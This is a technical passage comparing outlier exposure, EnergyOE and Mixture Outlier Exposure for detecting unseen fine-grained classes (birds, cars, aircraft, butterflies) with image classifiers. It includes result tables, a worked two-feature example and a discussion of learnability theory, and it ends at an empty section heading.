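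Work on anomaly detection, which separates normal images from everything else, suggests a similar limit. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) needed only 256 random outliers to beat the best earlier methods on an ImageNet test in which one class was normal and the rest were anomalies. But random photographs were not very informative as outliers when the anomalies were subtle, such as defects in manufactured parts.

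### Harder outliers and an energy margin

Once a network's predictions on an outlier are nearly uniform, p_k − 1/K is close to zero and the image contributes almost nothing more to training. OE with hard example mining (OE-M) therefore keeps the same loss but trains on the hardest outliers, those that the current network most confidently assigns to known classes. The idea comes from ATOM, a 2021 method for making detectors more robust.

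Hendrycks and colleagues had tried something similar by giving difficult outliers more weight. This improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise and other images without plausible local detail. That trade-off would suit fine-grained work if the hardest outliers in a general collection were hard enough.

EnergyOE, from the 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues that introduced the energy score, changes the loss instead. It sets a lower limit on the negative energy S of known images and an upper limit for outliers, and penalises violations by their square:

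$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\, a - S(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[\max(0,\, S(x') - b)^2\big].$$

This term replaces the uniform-target part of the OE loss, and the detector uses the negative energy as its score. Zhang and colleagues set a to 13 and b to 5 for Bird. They gave the whole term a weight of 0.1 because larger weights could reduce accuracy on the known classes.

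For an outlier above the limit, the gradient on logit z_k is 2(S − b)p_k. This is positive for every class, so training lowers all the logits, with the strongest push on the largest. EnergyOE thus reduces the overall level of the logits, which training toward the uniform target does not change. Images that already satisfy their limit have no effect on this part of the loss.

### The comparison on unseen classes

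Zhang and colleagues compared these methods in their four environments. The baseline, MSP, is the same classifier before training with outliers. The table shows TNR95 as a percentage for coarse- and fine-grained unknowns, averaged over the three splits.

| Environment | Unknowns | MSP | OE | OE-M | EnergyOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | coarse | 68.7 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Bird | fine | 22.4 | 21.4 | 20.1 | 19.1 |
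| Aircraft | coarse | 71.2 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Aircraft | fine | 21.4 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 22.4 |
| Car | coarse | 87.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Car | fine | 56.1 | 52.5 | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| Butterfly | coarse | 88.5 | 93.4 | 92.1 | 97.6 |
| Butterfly | fine | 32.8 | 31.0 | 31.7 | 30.9 |

(For OE-M on Butterfly, the paper's main results table repeats the Car figures. The correct ones are in its appendix.)

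Out of 1,000 pictures of butterflies, cars and aircraft, the plain bird classifier would accept 313 as known birds, and the one trained with OE would accept 20. Out of 1,000 photographs of unseen bird species, the plain classifier would accept 776 and the one trained with OE would accept 786. The outliers contained no butterflies, cars or aircraft, so the improvement on those pictures is generalisation, but it doesn't extend to unseen bird species.

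The small drop on unseen birds is weak evidence of harm. One point is about 22 photographs per split, and OE did slightly better than the baseline on one of the three splits. Over all twelve splits, OE lowered fine-grained TNR95 in nine and raised it by at most 0.6 points in the other three. The evidence of harm is strongest on Car, where TNR95 fell on every split, by 3.6 points on average. AUROC on held-out classes fell by an average of only 0.1 to 0.5 points in each environment.

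OE-M, which mines harder outliers, did worse than plain OE on unseen birds, aircraft and cars. It did slightly better on butterflies, but was still below the baseline. Even the hardest images in a collection without birds are evidently not close enough to birds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the general failure to the outliers not covering the region of feature space where many unseen birds lie.

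EnergyOE produced the only average gain on held-out classes, 1.0 point on Aircraft, and the largest loss, 9.9 points on Car. The Aircraft gain appeared on all three splits but amounts to about three photographs in each. The Car loss was mostly due to the energy score, not the outliers. Without outlier training, the energy score rejected only 43.8% of unseen cars, 12.3 points fewer than confidence did. EnergyOE improved on that energy score baseline by 2.4 points on Car and 2.1 points on Aircraft, with almost no change on Butterfly and Bird. Measuring what outlier training contributes therefore requires comparing detectors that use the same score.

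Averaged over the four environments, accuracy on the known classes fell by only 0.3 points with OE, 0.4 with OE-M and 0.1 with EnergyOE. The loss may be larger when known classes appear in unfamiliar conditions, since *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that OE cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%.

### Tests in papers from 2025 and 2026

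Recent papers still use OE as a baseline, but they don't always test it on held-out fine-grained classes. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as known data and draws the unknowns in its main tests from other datasets. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 52.2% with confidence alone and 13.8% with OE. The OE average includes two sets of unknowns on which it made no errors and a set of scenes of which it wrongly accepted 44.9%.

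Shen and colleagues also compare methods on near-OOD images, but leave out plain outlier exposure. In a further experiment, they used 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and 800 others as outliers. They could have used the remaining 100 classes as the unknowns, but again tested on other datasets.

*Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* (Li, Huang and Guan, 2026) tests held-out classes in the same four environments and on the same splits as the 2021 comparison. It reports a TNR95 of 21.4% for OE on held-out bird classes. However, all its TNR95 averages for OE match the earlier ones to the decimal, so they were probably copied and don't count as a replication. The AUROC columns are even less reliable, because OE, OE-M and EnergyOE have identical entries on both Bird and Butterfly, although their original results differ.

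*Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa, 2025) also describes a test on held-out birds, aircraft and butterflies. It reports no result for plain OE, but it does include MixOE, Zhang and colleagues' method of training on blends of known images and outliers. It lists an AUROC of about 99% for MixOE on Bird, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured about 80% on unseen birds and 97% to 98% on coarse-grained unknowns. A difference of almost 20 points for the same method and dataset suggests that the unknowns in the 2025 test were not really unseen birds, or that the two tests differ in some other way that the paper doesn't explain. The paper's figures are therefore weak evidence about fine-grained detection.

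## Finding out why near misses get through

After outlier exposure, the bird classifier rejected nearly every car and butterfly but still accepted most unseen birds. An unseen bird can get through for either of two reasons. The network may compute the same features for it as for a known species, in which case no score based on those features can separate the two. Or its features may be distinct, but the classifier is confident in that part of feature space because nothing in training made it uncertain there. A builder needs to know which is happening, because better-chosen outliers or a different score may fix the second problem, but the first requires the network to learn features that distinguish the two birds.

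### A classifier with two features

An invented example shows how training can succeed on every outlier and still fail on birds. A classifier separates two species using two features. The feature x₁ is 1 for a bird and 0 for anything else, and x₂ is bill length, on a scale that puts species A at 0 and species B at 1. Suppose training arrives at this difference between the logits:

$$z_B - z_A = 10\,x_1\,(x_2 - 0.5).$$

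With two classes, the softmax gives B a probability of 1/(1 + e^{−(z_B − z_A)}).

| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Logit difference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 0 | −5 | 0.993 |
| Species B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Any outlier | 0 | any value | 0 | 0.5 |
| New bird with a longer bill | 1 | 1.2 | 7 | 0.999 |
| New bird with a medium bill | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every outlier gets a probability of exactly 0.5 for each species, because x₁ = 0 cancels whatever x₂ contributes. The outlier loss is therefore at its minimum, log 2, and its gradient is zero. The classification loss is also close to zero, so a builder would see no problem in the training figures. Yet the classifier is more confident about the new long-billed bird than about either species it knows. Switching to the maximum logit wouldn't help, because if the two logits are equal and opposite, the larger one is 3.5 for the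 new bird and 2.5 for the known ones.

Mining harder outliers from the same pool doesn't help either. All the outliers have a confidence of 0.5, so none is harder than another. A real pool would be more varied, and might contain a long-nosed aeroplane with slightly birdlike features, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1.2. Its confidence is 0.67, so mining would select it. But the network can correct this error by replacing x₁ with x₁², which changes 0.1 to 0.01 and leaves 1 unchanged. The aeroplane's confidence drops to 0.52, while the new bird's stays at 0.999. To lower the bird's confidence reliably, the pool would need images with x₁ near 1, which means birds or things the network can't distinguish from birds. This fits the poor results of hard mining in the four fine-grained environments.

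The formula was chosen to fail, but a real network might be less confident about bills longer than B's. The outlier loss would be just as low for that network, so a builder can't use it to tell which of the two networks training has produced.

The long-billed bird in the table has different features from the known species, so a score that measured distance from them could flag it. Suppose another new species has the same bill length as B and differs from it only in wing colour, which the network ignores because bill length already separates A from B. Its features are then (1, 1), the same as B's, so no threshold or distance measure could separate the two until the network started to use wing colour.

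### Where the outliers lie in feature space

Zhang and colleagues looked for uncovered regions in real networks by mapping feature space. They used a classifier trained only on known classes because outlier exposure starts from such a model.

1. Freeze the network, so that its features can't change.
2. Add a layer that turns the 2,048 numbers in the feature vector into two, and a further layer that computes the class logits from those two.
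3. Train the added layers to classify known-class training images, without showing them any OOD image.
4. Pass all the images through and plot the pair of numbers for each one.

The coarse-grained unknowns occupied a fairly compact region, which the auxiliary outliers surrounded. A small portion of these unknowns overlapped one known cluster, and the rest lay relatively far from the known classes. The unseen fine-grained classes spread over a much wider area, with many images close to or inside known clusters, and the outliers did not cover much of that area. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this lack of coverage explains why the outliers help detect cars but not new birds.

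A two-dimensional picture is better evidence of gaps than of overlap. The added layer is a linear map, so images with identical features land on the same point. If no outlier lands near a bird, no outlier has that bird's features, and the gap is real. Overlap is much weaker evidence, because two images can land on the same point and still differ in the directions that the map discards. The map was also trained to separate the known classes from one another, so it may discard the direction a detector needs, one in which the known classes are all alike but a new species differs. The picture therefore can't prove that unseen birds lie inside the known clusters in the full feature space, or that the outliers enclose the cars there.

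It also shows the features before outlier training, which changes them. Even if the gap is real, filling it might not improve detection. Zhang and colleagues next tested this directly by blending known images with outliers to put training examples in the gap.

### How close the outliers are to the test images

Distances measured in the full feature space avoid the problems of a flat picture. Wang and colleagues scale each feature vector to length one, find the m auxiliary outliers closest to each OOD test image, and average the distances:

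$$\text{Dist}(D_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{aux}}) = \frac{1}{mN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d(h_i, a_{ij}).$$

Here N is the number of test images, h_i is the feature vector of image i, and a_i1 to a_im are its closest outliers. A second measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares each collection as a whole, using the similarities within and between the two. On both measures, networks trained with outlier exposure were worse at detecting unknowns that were farther from the outliers. The distances appear only in plots, so the study provides no numerical cut-off.

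This correlation could have other causes, but Wang and colleagues also changed the outliers while keeping the method the same. In their small tests, the networks learned classes from CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. One version of outlier exposure used 300,000 random images, and another used YFCC-15M, a general collection of about 15 million photographs. The table gives AUROC with confidence as the score, averaged over five runs.

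| Unknowns | No outliers | OE with 300,000 random images | OE with YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six other datasets (average) | 93.4 | 98.6 | 97.5 |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | 91.8 | 96.3 | 90.2 |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 93.8 | 99.3 | 91.2 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 90.2 | 98.7 | 88.2 |
| Held-out Tiny ImageNet classes | 79.8 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

Both collections clearly improved detection on the six other datasets. In the three tests with CIFAR unknowns, only the random images did, and YFCC-15M left the detector slightly worse than using no outliers. Wang and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores to the similarity between the random images and the test unknowns, because the random images' features overlapped with those of the unknowns more than YFCC-15M's did. The two collections also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. The comparison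 still shows that a high score for outlier exposure may depend more on the choice of outliers than on the training method.

Wang and colleagues used the Semantic Shift Benchmark for larger images and more classes, training a ResNet-50 with outliers from either Places or YFCC-15M. The AUROC values in this table are for the maximum logit, with easy unknowns before the slash and hard ones after it.

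| Known classes | No outliers | OE with Places | OE with YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Birds (CUB) | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
| Cars | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

Using pictures of scenes as outliers helped a little on ImageNet and hurt on all three fine-grained datasets. On birds, the drop was 9 points for easy unknowns and 5.5 for hard ones, and it was 12 points for easy unknowns when confidence was the score. These drops are far larger than in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, where outlier exposure changed AUROC on unseen birds by about 0.1 points. Distance to the outliers can't explain the difference, since neither study used birds as outliers. The outlier training may have weakened the classifiers themselves, but this is a guess because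 the comparison doesn't list their accuracy on known classes.

Shen and colleagues also found many errors with larger images. With 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as outliers, outlier exposure had an average FPR95 of 69.2% on other datasets. They don't report a figure for the same 100-class network without outliers, so we can't tell how much the outliers contributed.

The distance measure ignores the distance to the known classes, which is a weakness in fine-grained work. An unseen warbler may be moderately close to some outlier but much closer to a known warbler. Another check by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem. They pooled the known images with the auxiliary outliers and looked up the nearest neighbours of test images in the pool. The neighbours were outliers in the small benchmarks, but not consistently in the large ones. A builder can run the same check on spare held-out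 species and count how many of their images have an outlier as the nearest neighbour. If almost all the neighbours are known birds, the outliers are unlikely to affect the classifier's confidence on unseen species.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows this effect in a small experiment. A ResNet-18 learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, plus a class for unknowns trained on images of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the unknown class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. Similarly, when the outliers are furniture, an unseen bird resembles the known birds more than it resembles the outliers.

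### Features the classifier never needed

The same paper argues that near misses get through for a more basic reason than the choice of outliers. Training rewards a classifier only for telling known classes apart, so nothing in training leads it to learn anything else about them. A network that separates cars from trucks may never learn what distinguishes a truck from a dog. When a small network trained on those two classes was given images of dogs, it labelled them as trucks with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

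Two common kinds of score inherit this problem. Confidence and other scores based on logits measure how clearly the classifier prefers one known label to the rest. Feature-based scores measure how far an image lies from the training images in feature space. A standard example is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the distance to the nearest class centre μ_c and scales each direction by how much the known features vary in it:

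$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c),$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the known features. Neither preference nor distance is the same as novelty. A photograph that contains objects from two known classes makes the classifier hesitate although nothing in it is new. Across several models, scores based on logits separated such ImageNet photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

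The paper's clearest case of missing features is a ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Training only required the network to distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and dogs share most of the features that do so.

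This argument applies less fully to 200 species of bird. To separate so many species, a network has to use bill shape, wing bars, breast colour and other features, and a new species will often show an unusual combination of them. Even without outliers in training, AUROC on unseen birds was about 77% in the environments of Zhang and colleagues, and 79% to 88% on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, well above the figure for dogs. The network's features must therefore partly distinguish unseen birds from known ones. The argument is strongest for a new species that differs from its nearest relative in some way that no pair of known species does, like the wing colour in the invented example.

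The paper also proposes a way to measure missing features, which it calls an oracle because it uses information no real detector would have. A linear classifier is trained on the features of both known and unknown images to tell the two groups apart. Its AUROC on further images from both groups indicates how much usable information the features contain. Even with features from a very large vision transformer, pretrained on internet-scale data with a method called DINOv2, the oracle's error (100% minus its AUROC) was over 5% on unknown classes from the larger ImageNet collection.

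The paper's claim that this error is irreducible for every feature-based method is too strong. A linear classifier can only separate groups with a flat boundary, and groups it can't separate may still be separable with a curved one. The Mahalanobis score, for example, produces curved boundaries. A poor oracle result therefore strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that features are missing.

If the oracle result is good but detection is poor, the features contain the necessary information and the score doesn't use it. The paper found such a gap in four ImageNet models, where restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that worked best for a given set of unknowns raised AUROC by over 10 points on average. But the directions that suited one set of unknowns made detection of other sets worse, so a builder can't choose them without knowing roughly what the unknowns will be.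 This is a reason to use related outliers, which provide some of that knowledge.

For a bird classifier, a builder should train the oracle on some held-out species and test it on others, and use neither group in the final evaluation. An oracle trained and tested on the same unseen species may learn to recognise only those species, not novelty in general. If the oracle succeeds but the neighbours in the nearest-neighbour check are nearly all known birds, the features are adequate and the outliers are in the wrong place. If the oracle fails, it makes more sense to improve the features first.

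Using a larger or more widely pretrained network is the obvious way to get richer features, and it helps. With confidence as the score, FPR95 on unknown ImageNet classes was 83.2% for a ResNet-18 and 56.2% for the large DINOv2 model. General pretraining may still not provide the features a narrow subject requires. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that pretrained models are weak on new classes within one subject because they lack class-specific features. It also warns that fine-tuning on a single subject can erase the general features that distinguish images from outside it, so the oracle test is worth repeating after fine-tuning.

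### What known images alone cannot settle

Some near misses would get through even with the best possible network. Let V be the largest difference, over all possible regions of feature space, between the share of known images in a region and the share of unknown images in it. A detector that accepts 95% of known images must then accept at least 95% − V of the unknown ones:

$$\text{FPR95} \ge 95\% - V.$$

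If V is 60%, at least 35% of the unknowns get through, whichever score is used. If the two groups have identical features, V is zero and 95% get through, which is the same as guessing. A better network can increase V by separating features that used to coincide, but not when the photographs themselves look alike, as with the Tokara and Ijima's Leaf Warblers.

The bound doesn't show that current detectors have reached their limit. Zhang and colleagues' baseline wrongly accepted 77.6% of unseen birds, which implies only that V is at least 17.4% for that network, and V could be much larger.

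Overlap between known and unknown classes also limits what an algorithm can learn from known classes alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) and an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), study this limit mathematically. They define detection as learnable if some algorithm, given only known-class data, gets ever closer to the best achievable result as the data grow, whichever of the allowed combinations of known and unknown data it faces. No algorithm can do this if the allowed combinations include overlapping ones. Suppose known and unknown birds both occur at one point in feature space. The right decision there depends on which are more common, but photographs of known birds show only how common the known ones are, so two environments could supply the same training photographs and require opposite decisions.

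Fang and colleagues show that, even after the overlap is removed, detectors built from fully connected networks can learn the task only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images do form a finite set, but it is too large for this to be reassuring in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a related impossibility for detectors of any form, even under a weaker definition of learning that sets no fixed limit on the number of examples. This is because any finite set of photographs leaves gaps, and an image that falls between two known ones could show a known species or an unknown one.

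Detection does become learnable if a known minimum distance τ separates all known images from all unknown ones. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure accepts a point only if no unknown could lie there in any environment consistent with the training data. With a gap of τ, it accepts every point within τ of a training image. These neighbourhoods never include an unknown, and with enough training images they cover nearly all the known data. The required number of images can be fixed in advance only if the known data also lie within a region of limited size. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove learnability without a minimum gap, provided the known and unknown images don't overlap and the density of one group varies smoothly.

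These results fit the contrast between cars and new birds. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both meaning and style, as a car differs from a bird. For a lookalike species, any gap is small, and the number of training images needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks. In d dimensions, halving τ multiplies the number of neighbourhoods needed by roughly 2 to the power d, which is about 1,000 when d is only ten. The Bird environment has fewer than 40 training images per species.

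The theorems cover worst-case guarantees, so they don't predict how often a particular detector will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do better than the theory because real data are more regular than the worst case. The theorems also assume that the algorithm is trained without any unknowns. Auxiliary outliers relax that assumption by giving some information about where unknowns may lie, but outliers that look nothing like the known classes give very little information about unknowns that resemble them. A photograph of a sofa, for example, is little help in locating a new species of warbler.

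## Mixing known images with outliers

Ordinary outliers may lie too far from the known birds in feature space to affect a classifier's confidence in a new kind of bird. After mapping this gap, Zhang and colleagues proposed Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE), which blends outliers with known images to bring them closer. For example, blending a sofa into a photograph of a robin gives an image partway between the two, and the target confidence falls as the sofa's share grows. MixOE improved detection of unseen classes where plain outlier exposure had not. The gain is modest for birds, though, and about half of it also appears when the blends contain no outliers.

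### From a pair of images to a training target

Like outlier exposure, MixOE fine-tunes a classifier that has already learned the known classes. Each update goes as follows.

1. Take 32 known images with their labels and 32 unlabelled outliers, and pair them up.
2. Draw a number λ between 0 and 1 from the distribution Beta(α, α), which is symmetric around 0.5.
3. Mix each pair so that the known image contributes a share λ and the outlier a share 1 − λ.
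4. Give the mixed image a soft target, which combines the true label with an even spread over all K classes in the same proportions.
5. Add the ordinary classification loss on the unmixed known images to β times the loss on the mixed ones, and update the network.

With y for the true label (a probability of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others) and U for the even spread, the soft target is

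$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\,U,$$

and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixOE}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde{y}_k \log p_k(\tilde{x})\Big],$$

where x̃ is the mixed image. After training, the detector uses confidence as its score.

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of mixing, both of which other researchers had developed to improve ordinary classifiers. Mixup averages the two images pixel by pixel, like a double exposure:

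$$\tilde{x} = \lambda\, x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{out}}.$$

CutMix instead replaces a rectangle of one image with a piece of the other, and λ is then a share of the area. The two versions of the method are MixOE-linear and MixOE-cut. The targets in MixOE-cut are noisy because a rectangle covering 30% of the picture gives the same target whether it hides the whole bird or only the sky beside it.

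In a classifier of 200 species, a blend with λ = 0.7 gives the true species a target of 0.7 + 0.3/200 = 0.7015 and each of the other 199 a target of 0.0015. The table gives the targets for other values of λ. Its last column shows how much the true species' logit must exceed each of the others for the softmax to match the target, which is log(1 + Kλ/(1 − λ)).

| Share of the known image, λ | Target for the true species | Target for each other species | Lead in logits |
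|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | unlimited |
| 0.9 | 0.9005 | 0.0005 | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7015 | 0.0015 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5025 | 0.0025 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1045 | 0.0045 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |

At λ = 0, the mixed image is just the outlier and its target is uniform, so fixing λ at 0 reduces MixOE to outlier exposure. At any other value, the mixed image still carries information about the species. Even when a robin makes up only 10% of the mix, the model should assign "robin" 23 times the probability of any other bird.

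The gradient on a logit, which was p_k − 1/K for outlier exposure, is p_k − ỹ_k for a blend. If the classifier gives the λ = 0.7 blend a 95% probability of being a robin, the gradient on the robin's logit is 0.2485, so training lowers the logit. If the probability is only 40%, the gradient is −0.3015, so training raises the logit. Plain outlier exposure would lower it in both cases.

The setting α determines which blends are common. With α = 1 every λ is equally likely, with α = 2 most blends are near half and half, and with α = 0.4 most are nearly pure bird or nearly pure outlier. Zhang and colleagues tried all three values. For MixOE-linear they chose α = 1 in every environment, and for MixOE-cut they chose α = 2 on Aircraft and Car and α = 1 on Butterfly and Bird. They also tried 0.5, 1 and 5 for β, the weight of the blends relative to the unmixed images, and 5 worked best in every case.

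These settings are a reasonable starting point, but they may not be the best ones for unseen species. The best β, 5, was the largest tried, so a larger value might have done better. The tuning also used spare web images as unknowns, with no birds, cars, butterflies or aircraft among them, so it favoured settings that reject unrelated pictures. A builder with enough classes could instead leave a few species out of both training and the final test, and use them only for tuning.

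MixOE takes little compute to try, using 10 passes over the known images and half as many outliers as the other methods in the comparison. The project's code repository, *Towards OOD detection in fine-grained environments*, includes trained baseline weights, so anyone repeating the experiments can skip the 90 passes of ordinary training.

### Results on unseen classes

The table gives TNR95 as a percentage, averaged over the three splits of each environment. MSP is again the baseline.

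| Environment | Unknowns | MSP | OE | MixOE-linear | MixOE-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | fine | 21.4 | 20.1 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Aircraft | coarse | 71.2 | 98.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 |
| Car | fine | 56.1 | 52.5 | 63.0 | 68.9 |
| Car | coarse | 87.4 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Butterfly | fine | 32.8 | 31.0 | 38.5 | 40.2 |
| Butterfly | coarse | 88.5 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| Bird | fine | 22.4 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
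| Bird | coarse | 68.7 | 98.0 | 86.3 | 91.9 |

On held-out classes, MixOE-cut gained 8.0 points over the baseline on Aircraft, 12.8 on Car, 7.4 on Butterfly and 4.3 on Bird. It beat the baseline on all twelve splits in both AUROC and TNR95, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Out of 1,000 photographs of car models not seen in training, the baseline would accept 439 as known models and MixOE-cut would accept 311. For 1,000 photographs of unseen bird species, the figures are 776 and 733, so MixOE-cut improves on the baseline but still mistakes most photographs of new species for known ones.

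MixOE-linear was less consistent. Its gains averaged 6.1, 6.9, 5.7 and 4.3 points in the same order, but on the third Aircraft split its TNR95 was 16.5%, against 18.5% for the baseline, a difference of about seven photographs out of 330. AUROC on that split rose from 77.6% to 80.9%, so known and unseen aircraft were better separated overall. But the lowest scores among known images, which set the threshold, evidently fell far enough to cancel the benefit for TNR95.

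Bird is also the one environment where MixOE-cut is clearly worse than outlier exposure at rejecting unrelated pictures. Out of 1,000 images of butterflies, cars and aircraft, it would accept 81, compared with 20 for outlier exposure. MixOE-cut rejects 5.3 percentage points more of the unseen birds but 6.1 points fewer of the unrelated images, so it makes fewer mistakes on unknown inputs only if more than about 54% of them are unseen birds. That might well be true at a feeder camera, but probably not in an app where people upload whatever is on their phone.

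MixOE raised accuracy on the known classes, which is unusual for a method that trains with outliers. The average gain over the four environments was 1.1 points for MixOE-cut and 0.9 for MixOE-linear, while outlier exposure lost 0.3. On Bird, MixOE-cut raised accuracy from 82.1% to 83.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blends close to the known classes act as extra training images, which are valuable when each species has only a few dozen. The 10 additional passes alone can't explain the gain, because outlier exposure had the same number.

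### Mixing known images with each other

If blends help partly by serving as extra training images, blends of two known birds should help too. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the outlier in each pair with a second known image. The target then assigns probability λ to one species and 1 − λ to the other. The table shows how TNR95 changed from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Environment | Unknowns | Linear, known images only | MixOE-linear | Cut, known images only | MixOE-cut |
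|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | fine | +3.5 | +6.1 | +3.5 | +8.0 |
| Aircraft | coarse | +8.1 | +20.0 | −4.1 | +28.0 |
| Car | fine | +3.0 | +6.9 | +9.1 | +12.8 |
| Car | coarse | −2.0 | +12.2 | −12.2 | +12.5 |
| Butterfly | fine | +1.9 | +5.7 | +2.4 | +7.4 |
| Butterfly | coarse | −0.4 | +6.4 | −2.9 | +5.4 |
| Bird | fine | +2.5 | +4.3 | +2.3 | +4.3 |
| Bird | coarse | +2.3 | +17.6 | −4.4 | +23.2 |

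Mixing known images only with each other improved detection of unseen classes in every environment. On average across the four environments, it achieved 47% of MixOE's gain with linear mixing and 53% with cutting. It did little to help the classifier reject unrelated pictures and often made it worse at doing so.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness on unrelated images to the training targets. When a blend combines two species, the larger share is at least 50%, so every training image has a target confidence of at least 50%. Many of these blends lie far from the known classes in feature space. The classifier therefore learns to assign at least 50% confidence to one class in a region where it should favor none.

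The comparison may understate how well mixing known images works without outliers, because Zhang and colleagues tuned each method separately, again on unrelated web images, where mixing known images tends to hurt performance. On Bird and Butterfly, they chose β = 0.5 for it, a tenth of MixOE's weight. The two cut versions had identical settings on Aircraft and Car, where the outliers added 4.5 and 3.7 points to the gain on unseen classes.

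Combining blends of known images with the ordinary outlier exposure loss, which is meant to minimize confidence on unrelated pictures, worked badly. Accuracy on the known classes fell by up to 10%, and TNR95 dropped below the baseline by up to 10% on coarse-grained unknowns and 20% on fine-grained ones.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is manifold intrusion, where training assigns conflicting targets to images with nearly the same features. In their maps of feature space, some outliers lie on top of blends of two known images. Suppose half the training images at such a point are blends of a robin and a wren, with a target of 0.5 for each of those two species, and the other half are outliers, with a target of 0.005 for each of the 200 species. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives the robin and the wren about 0.25 each, which is wrong for both the blends and the outliers. MixOE largely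 avoids this conflict because it sets every target by a single rule, based on how much of the known image is left.

The explanation is plausible, but a flat map is weak evidence of overlap. The paper reports only the worst losses for this combination and gives no results by environment, so it isn't clear how often the method fails this badly.

### Whether the blends resemble new species

In the maps by Zhang and colleagues, the blends spread from the outliers into the known clusters, across the area where many unseen species lie. The same caution about flat maps applies here.

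A more basic reason for doubt is that blending a bird with a sofa produces a partial bird, never a complete bird with an unfamiliar bill. In the hypothetical classifier with one feature for being a bird and another for bill length, training on such blends controls how confidence falls as the bird fades out. The classifier could achieve a low loss and still classify the new long-billed species with 99.9% confidence.

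So at least part of the gain may come from regularisation, which means changing training to keep a network from fitting its data too closely. The blends of known images support this reading, because they produced about half the improvement without any outliers. The higher accuracy on known classes is also what one would expect from a good regulariser.

Cutting may also teach the classifier to lower its confidence when some of a known class's features are missing. When a piece of sofa covers a robin's head, the wings and tail remain and the target confidence drops. An unseen thrush likewise has some features of a known species and lacks others, so the classifier should be less sure of it. This would fit the large gain from cutting on Car, where even blends of known cars added 9.1 points, but it is a guess that the published experiments don't test.

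Mixing in outliers instead of only known images adds 3.7 points on Car and 4.5 on Aircraft, but the content of the outlier images may not be the cause. The targets also differ, because confidence falls to 1/K in MixOE but only to 50% in known-only mixing. Replacing every outlier with a blank grey image while keeping MixOE's targets would be one way to separate the two effects, but the paper's ablations don't include this run. If detection of unseen birds stayed the same without real outliers, a builder wouldn't need to collect them for that purpose.

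Regularisation by mixing can also worsen detection, depending on the score used. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) traced the poor detection of some widely used pretrained models from the torchvision library mainly to Mixup and to label smoothing, which moves a little of each target's probability from the true class to the others. Both lowered the largest logit more for known images than for OOD ones, so scores based on logits separated the two groups less well.

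MixOE sets confidence directly through its targets, so confidence is the natural score to use with it. Anyone who prefers the maximum logit or the energy score should test that score again after training with any kind of mixing. It is also worth testing before fine-tuning, because downloaded weights may already have been trained with Mixup.

### A rerun with scenes as outliers

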